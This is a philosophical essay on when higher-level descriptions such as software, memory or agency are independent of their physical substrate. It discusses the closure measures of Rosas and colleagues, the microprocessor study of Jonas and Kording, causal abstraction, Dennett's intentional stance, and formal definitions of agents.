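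Other critics accept List's model but doubt that it answers the traditional worry about free will. Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, agrees that a deterministic lower level can support an indeterministic higher one. He objects that although theories of choice use "options" to explain what people do, this doesn't show that people have the kind of control that would make it fair to blame them. Galeazzi and Rendsvig, in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, likewise find the model formally consistent but think it falls short of its philosophical aim. List's notion of possibility seems good enough for understanding how beliefs and goals explain action, but blame may well require more.

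In List's model, the agent's level can branch above a deterministic physical level only if two physical forms of the same agential state lead to different results. At the fork, then, physical detail is relevant to what the agent will do, even given everything the agent's level describes. List's fork therefore requires conditional irrelevance to fail, whereas the reply to Kim works best when it holds. Conditional irrelevance can fail for a person at one time and hold at another. While someone is undecided between tea and coffee, small differences in the brain may determine which they choose. Once they have settled on coffee, their hand may go to the coffee pot whichever of many neural forms the intention takes.

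### Irrelevant to what, and under what conditions?

A claim that low-level detail is irrelevant must specify the outcome it is irrelevant to and the conditions under which this holds. The same detail may affect how a hand moves but not where it goes. Conditions matter too, since Smolensky's network followed Ohm's law only when it had enough time, and a pattern of wants and actions that holds in a rested person may fail in an exhausted one.

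To find out whether a low-level detail is irrelevant to an outcome, an investigator has to choose the outcome and the conditions, vary the detail while keeping the belief or goal the same, and see whether the outcome changes. Multiple realisability can't settle the question, and neither can determinism, which is compatible with the detail being relevant or irrelevant. It is hard to alter a brain while keeping a belief the same, and hard to check that the belief hasn't changed. The test is much easier with computers, because engineers can run the same program on different hardware. Researchers have used such systems to develop formal measures of how far one level is independent of the level below.

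## What makes software independent of its hardware, and can that be measured?

A program that adds two numbers gives the same answer on a phone and a laptop, although their circuits and speeds differ. Someone who knows the values of a and b can predict the result of c = a + b without knowing anything about transistors. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) start from this example and develop a test that could find similarly independent levels in gases, networks and brains. Computers are a good place to begin because engineers made their levels independent on purpose and know how they did it.

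### How engineers make hardware detail irrelevant

A digital chip runs on voltages, which vary continuously, and its transistors are never exactly alike. Engineers handle this variation by setting thresholds. In TTL, a long-used family of 5-volt circuits, a circuit sending a 0 must output at most 0.4 volts, and the receiving circuit must read anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0. A circuit sending a 1 must output at least 2.4 volts, and the receiver must read anything above 2.0 volts as a 1. Noise on the wire can therefore shift a signal by up to 0.4 volts without changing how the receiver reads it. The receiver then outputs a fresh signal within the same output limits, so small errors disappear at each stage instead of adding up.

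Thresholds can't help when a disturbance is large enough to turn a 0 into a 1. For these cases engineers store extra bits. The simplest method is to keep three copies of each bit and go with the majority. If each copy has a 1 in 100 chance of flipping, and the copies flip independently, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them flip:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 3 in 10,000. Working computers use codes that need fewer extra bits. A common one adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, enough to repair any single flipped bit.

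An instruction set is a fixed list of the operations that a processor offers, such as adding the contents of two registers (small stores inside the processor). It specifies what each operation must do to the registers and the memory. Chip designers can build the operations however they like, as long as each one has the specified effect. A program written for an instruction set will run on any chip that follows it, including chips designed after the program was written.

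All of these are coarse-grainings. Many voltages count as a 0, four of the eight three-bit patterns count as a 1, and many different circuits count as an adder. The hardware maintains these groupings by pulling stray voltages back into range and repairing flipped bits. Multiple realisability alone would not maintain them. Without these corrections, many voltages could still stand for a 0, but after enough steps they would no longer all have the same effects.

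Ellis (2020), in *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts*, divides machines into levels, from particles and atoms through crystals and transistors to processors and whole computers. Each level has an "effective theory" that reliably relates starting conditions to outcomes in that level's own terms. Ellis also argues that the particle level of a digital computer is not causally complete by itself, because algorithms determine the outcomes. The stored program is itself a pattern of electric charges, so a complete physical description of the computer would include it. A programmer could still ignore almost everything else in that description, whether or not Ellis is right about causal completeness.

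### Where the separation fails

An instruction set usually fixes what each operation does but not how long it takes. The same program may finish in a second on one machine and a minute on another, and attackers have worked out secret keys by timing programs that use them. Many processors slow down when they get hot, and a badly overheated one may make mistakes. The contents of a memory cell can also change by accident, for example when a stray particle strikes it or heavy use of neighbouring cells disturbs its charge. Error correction repairs most of these memory faults, but a single flipped bit that it misses can crash a correct program.

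In each case, someone who knows both the program and the state of the hardware will predict what happens better than someone who knows only the program. Software is independent of its hardware only for the outcomes that engineers set out to protect, and only at the temperatures, voltages and loads they allowed for. The result of a calculation is usually one of those outcomes, but the time it takes is not.

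### A chip studied as if it were a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would reveal how a system works if applied to one that people already understand. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a virtually identical version, in Atari's early game console. Another team had dissolved the casings of several of these chips in acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and mapped all 3,510 switching transistors and their connections. A simulation built from this map gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and it is accurate enough to run the original games. This illustrates software's independence from its hardware, since the same games run on simulated transistors inside a modern computer. That independence doesn't extend to speed,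 because the simulation runs at about 1,000 clock cycles per second, while the original chip ran at more than a million.

The "behaviours" were three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds of each game starting up with nobody playing. In one experiment they damaged the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

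| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) A researcher who found that damage to a small piece of brain abolished one behaviour might conclude that the piece was specialised for it. By the same reasoning, some of the 186 transistors would be specialised for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that only one game happened to need during start-up.

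Other methods did little better. When Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse, some transistors appeared to respond strongly to the brightness of the latest point on the screen, although the ones they examined have no direct role in setting it. Average activity within regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. Testing whether one region's past activity improved forecasts of another's revealed some real connections but missed an obvious one in Pitfall, from the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, to the other registers. Summarising all the transistors' activity in six signals did pick out the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. Even so, nobody could have worked out from these results what electrical engineering students learn,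 which is that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out with an adder and other circuits, and stores the result.

In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador largely agrees that current methods might never show how the brain computes, while Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison of brain and chip "provocative, but misleading". Jonas and Kording accept that brains and chips differ, but reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it has a single type of transistor, it has no randomness and every part of it is accessible. This reply is reasonable, but the study has a narrower weakness. Jonas and Kording recorded only the start-up of three complicated games and had no control over which instructions the chip was carrying out. They say that damaging transistors would have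 taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation.

The chip has a level of description that is almost completely independent of its hardware, and anyone with the manual can use it to predict what a program will do. Yet in the study, standard methods did not reveal that level, even with large amounts of perfect low-level data. Failing to find beliefs or goals in recordings of neurons would therefore be weak evidence that the brain has no such level.

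The results of damaging transistors are also compatible with the independence of software. More than half of the damaged transistors were necessary for at least one game, so the games do depend on the hardware. But the programmer claims only that, while the hardware works, its details make no further difference once the contents of the registers and memory are fixed. That claim does not cover a chip with a transistor forced to stay on, because the chip is no longer working as designed.

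### Three kinds of closure

Scientists often call a level closed when it has this kind of independence. In *Emergence*, a review of how wholes come to differ from their parts, McKenzie (2025) treats a level as well defined if it is closed. One of McKenzie's examples is literature, where the idea of a genre may not depend on any language's alphabet, spelling or grammar. Rosas and colleagues define closure precisely enough to calculate it.

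Let X be the lower-level process, recorded moment by moment, and let Z be the higher-level process that results from coarse-graining X. The calculation uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A tip that settles the toss of a fair coin is worth 1 bit, and a tip that changes nothing is worth 0. The higher level is informationally closed if

I(past of Z ; future of Z) = I(past of X ; future of Z)

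for every length of future. Because Z is calculated from X, the right-hand side can never be smaller than the left. The two are equal when someone who has followed every lower-level detail can predict the higher level no better than someone who has followed only the higher level. This resembles conditional irrelevance, but it concerns prediction and covers the whole future of the level.

Rosas and colleagues define causal closure by sorting histories into groups. Two histories of Z belong in the same group if they give the same probabilities for everything Z could do next. These groups, and the probabilities of moving between them, make up the ε-machine of Z, the smallest model that predicts Z as well as its entire history does. Sorting the more detailed histories of X by what they imply for the future of Z gives the υ-machine of Z. The level is causally closed if the states of the two machines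 correspond one to one, so that Z's own history reflects every lower-level difference that affects Z's future.

The lower level, X, has an ε-machine that predicts it in full detail. The higher level, Z, is computationally closed if merging states of that machine yields the ε-machine of Z. Someone with a complete theory of the lower level could then simplify it to get the theory of the higher level.

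Kim also used "causally closed" in his argument, but he meant that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. A level can be closed in Rosas and colleagues' sense even if Kim's claim is true, because their definition concerns which differences matter to the level's future.

### Foraging and resting

A hypothetical animal's brain has four possible states. The animal forages in states 1 and 2 and rests in states 3 and 4. The table gives the chance of moving from each state to each of the others in one step. The last column gives the total chance of moving to state 3 or 4.

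| Current state | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | Chance of resting next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (forage) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 (forage) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 (rest) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 (rest) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A foraging animal has a 0.3 chance of resting next, whichever of the two hidden states it is in, and a resting animal has a 0.6 chance of continuing to rest. The level of foraging and resting is therefore closed, even though the hidden states differ. For example, an animal in state 1 has a 0.5 chance of staying there at the next step, while an animal in state 2 has a 0.1 chance of moving to state 1. These differences affect only which hidden state comes next, not whether the animal forages or rests.

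If the second row is changed to (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4), an animal in state 1 still has a 0.3 chance of resting next, but an animal in state 2 now has a 0.6 chance. Over a long period this animal spends about 59% of its foraging time in state 1 and 41% in state 2, so an observer who sees only that it is foraging should put the chance of rest at about 0.42. Someone who could see the hidden state would predict better, putting the chance at 0.3 or 0.6. Remembering what the animal did a step earlier hardly helps the observer, because the chance is 0.419 if it was resting then and 0.425 if it was foraging.

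Mutual information puts a size on the difference:

| | Information about the next behaviour from the current behaviour | Information about the next behaviour from the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Original animal | 0.066 bits | 0.066 bits |
| Changed animal | 0.023 bits | 0.054 bits |

The figures are small because both animals are hard to predict. Closure requires only that hidden detail does not improve the prediction, even if the prediction is poor. For the changed animal, the hidden state more than doubles the available information.

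Rosas and colleagues derive the same rule from a chain of three states. If a coarse-graining merges two states, then for every group, both states must have the same chance of leading to it. Few groupings meet this condition. Of the three ways to sort the original animal's four states into two pairs, only the one that separates foraging from resting is closed. Anyone can invent a higher-level description, so finding that one is closed is informative.

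### Which kind of closure implies which?

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure always occur together. They define both machines by the probabilities of different futures given the past, which makes the result less surprising than they suggest it might be, even though one kind of closure seems to concern prediction and the other causes. Concluding that intervening on the higher level would control its future requires the further assumption that these probabilities stay the same when someone intervenes.

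They also prove that a causally closed level is computationally closed if each higher-level state depends only on the lower-level state at the same moment. The grouping into foraging and resting meets this condition. Without it, a level can be causally closed without being computationally closed, for instance when the higher-level variable is the lower-level one delayed by one step. For these proofs, they assume that the process moves between separate states in separate steps and that its statistics don't change over time.

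The converse does not hold. In an example that Rosas and colleagues adapt from earlier work, states 1 and 2 form group A, and states 3 and 4 form group B. States 1 and 3 always lead to A, and states 2 and 4 always lead to B, with both states in the next group equally likely. To someone who sees only the groups, the sequence looks like tosses of a fair coin. The ε-machine of such a sequence has one state, and merging all the states of any machine produces a one-state machine, so the level is computationally closed. But someone who knows the current state can predict the next group with certainty. Computational closure alone is therefore poor evidence that a level is independent.

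Informational closure holds trivially for a quantity that never changes and for pure noise. Rosas and colleagues deal with these cases by comparing ε-machines, since the machine for pure noise has a single state and carries out no computation. Closure tests whether lower-level detail matters to a higher level, and a level can pass this test without containing anything like a belief or a goal.

### Memory in a network of neurons

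The same test applies to the Hopfield network, a simple model of how brains might store memories in the connections between neurons. Each neuron is either on (+1) or off (−1), and a memory is a pattern of ons and offs across all of them. If the network stores one memory, two neurons have a positive connection when they match in that memory and a negative connection when they differ. With several memories, the connection strengths from each one add up. At each step, every neuron sums its inputs, and the total sets its chance of being on at the next step. If the network starts in a partial or damaged version of a memory, it tends to move towards the complete memory.

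Rosas and colleagues describe this network at a higher level by its overlap with each memory, which is 1 for a perfect match, −1 for the exact opposite and about 0 for an unrelated pattern. Suppose four neurons store the memory (+1, +1, −1, −1). If only the fourth neuron is wrong, the overlap is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and it is the same if only the first is wrong. The input to each neuron is the overlap multiplied by that neuron's value in the memory, so the inputs are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 in both cases. With a moderate amount of noise (β = 2 in the model's equations), each neuron has an 88% chance of matching the memory at the next step, so knowing which neuron is wrong doesn't help predict that step if the overlap is already known.

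The result holds for any number of neurons and memories, as long as the description includes one overlap for each memory. Someone could then predict, simulate and control memory retrieval through a few overlaps, even in a network with thousands of neurons. The result is exact because the connections contain only the stored memories. If connection strengths also varied at random, as one would expect in living tissue, details that the overlaps leave out could affect the next step. The result does not show whether real brains come close enough to this ideal.

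Rosas and colleagues point out that, in their approach, higher-level processes still depend in some sense on what a system is made of. The lower-level causes determine which higher-level processes the system can run. For example, rewiring a Hopfield network's connections could destroy its memories, even though no single neuron's state matters once the overlaps are known.

### Matching an algorithm to a system

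The closure test can show that a level is self-contained, but it does not start from any particular idea of what the level is doing. Causal abstraction does. An investigator proposes an algorithm, says how states of the system translate into states of the algorithm, and checks whether interventions have matching effects. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define it, the match requires that

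translation of (the system's state after an intervention) = the algorithm's state after the translated intervention

for every intervention in an agreed set. Jonas and Kording could have used a test like this. They remark that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the test with a task from animal psychology. A child or a chimpanzee sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural algorithm checks each pair separately for a match, then returns "yes" if the two results are the same.

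Their example of a system that runs this algorithm is a small artificial neural network whose inputs are 0s and 1s. For each pair, one unit takes the value 1 if only the first object is a 1, and another takes the value 1 if only the second object is. Otherwise they are 0. A matching pair therefore gives (0, 0), and a differing pair gives (1, 0) or (0, 1). The rest of the network adds up the two units for each pair and puts out the size of the difference between the totals, where 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no". (This leaves out two units that the task does not need. With the weights as printed, they would make the network answer wrongly when both pairs differ.)

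Suppose that the first pair is (1, 1) and the second is (0, 1). The algorithm finds that the first pair matches and the second does not, and it says "no". An experimenter now leaves the inputs alone and overwrites the two units for the first pair:

| Units for the first pair | Translation | Network's output | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), as in the normal run | The pair matches | 1, meaning "no" | No |
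| (1, 0), set by the experimenter | The pair differs | 0, meaning "yes" | Yes |
| (0, 1), set by the experimenter | The pair differs | 0, meaning "yes" | Yes |

In every row the network's behavior matches the algorithm's. The last two rows show that it makes no difference which unit is active, so the algorithm can leave that detail out. A full test would repeat the procedure for all inputs and both pairs. This kind of test gives much stronger evidence than a correlation like that between some of the chip's transistors and the brightness of the screen, because the experimenter changes the proposed variable and sees the predicted change in the answer.

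Networks that learn from examples are rarely so tidy. Geiger and an earlier team studied one that had learned this task and found no groups of units that matched the steps of the algorithm. They found a match only after applying a rotation, which describes a layer's activity as weighted mixtures of units instead of single units. This translation is simple, but allowing it raises the question of which translations to accept.

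Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if translations can be arbitrarily complicated, then under modest conditions a network that performs a task counts as running every algorithm for that task. A translation can be so complicated that it does the computing itself, and then we learn little about the system from the match. Geiger and colleagues are still inclined to accept the permissive definition of running an algorithm, because the translation does in principle let an experimenter control the system. They add that a claim that a system runs an algorithm can be true without explaining much. A good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs. For example, a child who uses the algorithm for matching pairs, and who can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, should manage the task with arrows too. This seems the right standard, though it means that a single successful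 match on familiar inputs does not settle which algorithm a system uses.

### Hidden causes and near misses

Both tests are easiest to trust when investigators can observe the whole system. If they miss something, a level may look closed even though interventions on it would fail. Suppose unrecorded hunger makes an animal forage now and again an hour later. Its current foraging then predicts its later foraging, but stopping it from foraging now would not make it less likely to forage later. Rosas and colleagues accept that with partial records their causal states are only the best available guess. They also say the method is hard to apply to data from large systems, because the ε-machines can become too big to estimate.

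Their definitions are also exact. If the animal's chance of resting next were 0.30 from state 1 and 0.31 from state 2, the level would not be closed, though the difference would matter to hardly anyone studying it. An ordinary laptop's software is not a closed level by this standard either, because a charge leaking out of a memory cell can help someone predict an error that nothing in the program would lead them to expect.

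Some methods search for groupings that are nearly closed, and causal abstraction also has approximate versions, so investigators can choose between a simple, approximate description and a more complicated, exact one. For example, a network might follow a simple algorithm on every input except one. A more complicated algorithm that included the exception would match the network perfectly, but Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simple one may explain more, because it lets us describe the exception as a mistake. Anyone who wants to say that a system represents something wrongly has to prefer a slightly inaccurate description for the same reason.

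When a system falls just short of closure, the natural measure of the shortfall is how much information the lower level adds, which was about 0.03 bits per step for the changed animal. How much an investigator can tolerate depends on how much harm a wrong prediction would do. The average can also be small even when rare failures are serious. A memory fault that occurs once a year adds almost nothing to the average, but on the day it happens, the state of that memory cell may be the most useful fact to know about the computer.

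## When is a higher-level description a description of an agent?

Closure alone cannot show that a level describes an agent, because many things that nobody would call agents have levels that are closed, or nearly so. A forecaster can predict much of tomorrow's weather from pressure, temperature and humidity without tracking individual molecules. A homeowner can predict what a thermostat will do from the room's temperature and the dial setting, whatever mechanism is inside it.

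### Three stances

Christian List relies on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Dennett set out an early version of it in *Intentional Systems* (1971), and in *True Believers* (1981) he presented it as one of three strategies for predicting what a system will do.

From the physical stance, an observer predicts the system from its materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer ignores the materials and assumes the system will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell from the dial when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But they would need the physical stance to predict what the clock would do if someone pumped it full of liquid helium. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act to get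 what it wants. People predict both one another and chess computers this way. For example, they expect the computer not to take a knight if it would then lose a rook.

Dennett holds that if this strategy makes many reliable predictions about a thing's behaviour, the thing really does have beliefs. He answers the objection that the strategy works on everything by requiring that it give us predictive power we didn't already have. His example is the lectern in his lecture room, which we could say believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit.

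We can predict what people will do without calculating their physical movements. Suppose someone overhears Mrs Gardner learn by telephone that the caller will be home with the boss within the hour, and ask the caller to pick up some wine. The eavesdropper can predict that a car will stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. A Martian who knew only physics could make the same prediction, but would have to calculate the car's entire route, including the braking that prevented a collision five miles away.

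### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett explains what the eavesdropper has found and the Martian has missed. He starts with pictures made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, but some of the dots are wrong at random. Describing a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A different method is to give the rule and list the exceptions, and the saving depends on how many there are:

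| Share of dots that are wrong | Bits needed to identify them |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

These figures assume the most efficient code and leave out the few bits needed to state the rule. At 50% the rule saves no bits, and the picture is indistinguishable from noise. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

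His next example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. This rule is the entire physics of the grid. It produces a five-cell shape called a glider, which returns to its original shape every four ticks, one square further along a diagonal. Anyone can therefore predict that after 400 ticks the glider will be 100 squares further along, provided nothing gets in its way.

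In principle, someone could build a computer out of gliders and other shapes, using around ten trillion cells, and program it to play chess. An observer who realised this could predict what the grid would do by looking for a good chess move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. The prediction could fail if the program played badly or debris broke the machine, but it would take vastly less effort.

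Gliders are real patterns too, but they aren't agents. Compression separates real levels from invented ones, but a description of an agent must also compress behaviour using beliefs and goals. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, suggests that such a description is worth having when it unites behaviour that no single mechanism unites. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensations, and physiologists are unlikely to find anything common to all these episodes but absent from the animal's other behaviour. The goal of getting food unites them. A single mechanism already unites everything a thermostat does, so saying that it wants the room at 65 degrees adds nothing.

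### Acting differently in a different world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as one chosen for the purpose, but it would not change to fit a wider pipe. The paper uses this example to argue that a compact description of what a system actually does is not enough to identify it as an agent.

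One of their examples is a mouse standing on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. A quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the cheese with a probability of

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and choosing left gets it with a probability of 0.3. If an experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, these probabilities swap. A mouse that learns of the change and wants the cheese will start to choose left. A single choice between left and right is too short to compress, but the experiment still reveals the goal.

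Thermostats fail this test. If an engineer changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Designers who knew of the change would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

### The problem of trivial agents

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn this idea into a definition that applies at any level. In their causal models, each variable has a mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its inputs. The mouse's mechanism is its policy for choosing left or right. Its context consists of all the other mechanisms, such as how slippery the ice is and where the cheese tends to be. A mechanism counts as an agent, relative to a utility function that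 scores outcomes, if in every context

the policy adopted is one of those with the highest expected utility.

Investigators can replace "highest expected utility" with another standard of rationality.

The definition has the same problem as the lectern example. If the utility is 5 whatever happens, every policy has an expected utility of 5, so every policy is among the best and everything is an agent. Attributing a constant utility never leads to a false prediction because it leads to no predictions. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that also responds differently to the same inputs in at least two contexts. This excludes the rock, the lectern and the thermostat.

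Even with this repair, a hinge that rusts in damp climates satisfies both conditions, because it responds differently to the same push in different contexts and can be assigned a constant utility. To exclude the hinge, investigators should also require a utility that rules out some of the ways the system could have responded. The mouse meets this requirement because wanting the cheese rules out running away from it.

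### A part that predicts and a whole that pursues reward

The definition helps with a puzzle about actor-critic systems, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The critic aims only to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The actor aims only to choose the action with the highest prediction. The puzzle is that the whole system seems to pursue reward even though neither part aims at it.

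Suppose the actor can go left or right, either choice may lead to a red room or a green one, and each room has some chance of containing a reward. In the first row of the table below, going left leads to the green room 20% of the time, so an accurate critic predicts 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for left.

| Chance of reward (red, green) | Chance of reaching green (left, right) | Critic's prediction (left, right) | Actor's choice |
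|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.26, 0.66 | Right |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.74, 0.34 | Left |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.74, 0.34 | Left |

Whenever an experimenter changes the rewards or the routes, the actor-critic system switches to the action that brings more reward. Yet a standard method for reading incentives off a causal diagram suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence which room the system reaches. The actor's score doesn't depend on the room once the critic's predictions are fixed, and the critic's choice doesn't affect the room. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that a model with a single agent might describe the system better. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it does, by extending causal abstraction to models that contain agents. Their simpler model leaves out the critic and has one agent, which maximises the true reward.

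The proof assumes that the critic has finished learning and predicts perfectly, and it covers only interventions on the actions, the rooms and the rewards. If someone tampered with the critic so that it always predicted 1 for left and 0 for right, the actor would go left even in the first row. The simpler model could not represent this tampering because it has no variable for the critic. So describing the whole system as pursuing reward is accurate and useful only while the critic predicts correctly.

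### Can parts that never adapt form an agent?

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a higher-level variable cannot emerge as a non-trivial agent when three conditions hold. The mechanisms of the parts that make up the variable are the same in every context, the higher-level description keeps every distinction among the inputs to which those parts respond, and every higher-level intervention corresponds to some lower-level one. This is because the whole can't change how it responds if none of its parts do, as long as the description keeps its inputs distinct.

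The condition about inputs matters because coarse-graining them can make a system look like an agent. Suppose a lamp comes on in fog and stays off in rain, and an observer records only whether each day is wet. In a place where 90% of wet days are foggy, the lamp comes on for 90% of them, and in a place where 10% are foggy, it comes on for 10%. The observer might conclude that the lamp adapts to the climate, although its wiring is the same in both places. Recording fog and rain separately would remove that impression.

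### Countries as agents

People often say that a country wants something. To find out when this description works, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each citizen had preferences about pollution at home and worldwide, and each country chose its level of pollution by a voting rule. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in each country's preferences. They then predicted pollution by treating each country as a single agent, and compared the errors with those from assuming pollution would stay the same.

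| Voting rule | Error, treating countries as agents | Error, assuming no change | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves: payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country maximises its citizens' total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median: the country adopts the middle vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator: a citizen drawn at random decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

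The first result mainly checks the method, because under that rule a country provably behaves like a single agent with preferences of the assumed form. The median result is more informative because nothing guaranteed it. Under a random dictator, the country has no stable preferences between draws. Someone who knew which citizen had been drawn could treat the country as an agent with that citizen's preferences, so this lower-level detail makes a large difference to the prediction.

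Whether a group counts as an agent also depends on the standard of rationality. Suppose two players each receive a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing otherwise. If each player gives the best response to the other's choice, they can get stuck at 0, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1, so the pair does not count as one agent. If each player instead assumes that the other will adapt, both pick 1 and the pair does count.

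### How much depends on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices of this kind, which they call a reference frame. They adopt a definition of agency with four conditions and argue that each one requires a choice:

| Condition | What the observer has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system is separate from its surroundings | Where to draw the boundary | A stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or part of the world |
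| It is the source of its actions | Which causal variables to include | A wall falls, but the movement comes from a wrecking ball |
| It has a goal | Which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees |
| It adapts | Which changes count | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule never changes |

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. They offer a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and leave open how to choose a frame. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard similarly deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further and questions whether agents can be distinguished from non-agents even in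 principle.

The free energy principle raises the same issue for predictive theories of the brain. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, object that the principle leaves unclear whether a model belongs to the system or to the observer. They discuss the Watt governor, in which spinning arms close a steam valve as an engine speeds up. A mathematician can describe the governor as inferring the causes of its inputs, although it contains no separate model of them. Similarly, a simple vehicle with its sensors wired directly to its motors can seem to seek a light. Being able to describe a system as minimising free energy is therefore not evidence that it has beliefs or goals.

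Horibe and Suzuki distinguish the observer's coarse-graining from the system's own. On their account, an agent compresses its own fine detail into a few variables, which then constrain that detail. They also require an agent to generate its own goals, which in their view bacteria do and engineered machines so far do not. One of their examples is *E. coli*, which responds to warmth by preparing for a lack of oxygen. When experimenters reversed the usual link between warmth and low oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker response.

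The first part of the proposal is useful because investigators can look for variables that have causal effects inside a system. The requirement about the origin of goals is less convincing. Evolution changed the bacteria over generations, much as designers might change a thermostat, so no single bacterium need have revised its own response. And if two systems would respond in the same way to every intervention, beliefs and goals explain their behavior equally well, whether those goals came from a designer or from natural selection.

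### Does dependence on a frame make agency unreal?

If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h relative to the carriage of a train moving at 100 km/h, the passenger's speed relative to the ground is 105 km/h. The speed depends on the frame, but it is still real, and an observer can get it wrong within either frame. The same is true of agency. In the simulated countries, the investigators used the same definition of an agent and the same form of utility for all three voting rules, and the description failed for one of them, so choosing the frame did not guarantee that the description would succeed. Dennett similarly holds that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter.

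The comparison with speed is imperfect because physicists have rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has comparable rules for agency. Some frames are still better than others. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, separates two issues in Dennett's account. How well a description compresses the data is a mathematical fact, while its users decide how much detail they can do without and how much calculation they can manage. Attributing a goal to a system is justified if it predicts what the system will do in new contexts better than an equally simple description without goals. Saying that a person wants a drink meets this test because it also predicts that they will walk to the tap, whereas saying that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees predicts its behavior no better than a description of its switch.

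More than one description may meet this standard. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. They usually make the same predictions, but sometimes they disagree, such as about whether she will order steak or lobster, and each is right about equally often. Dennett thinks that both may have found real patterns and that there need be no deeper fact about which of them is right. Someone who studied her brain closely might predict the order better than either, though with far more work. If Dennett is right, what Ella wants is partly indeterminate, but the many correct predictions the observers share are still evidence that she is an agent.

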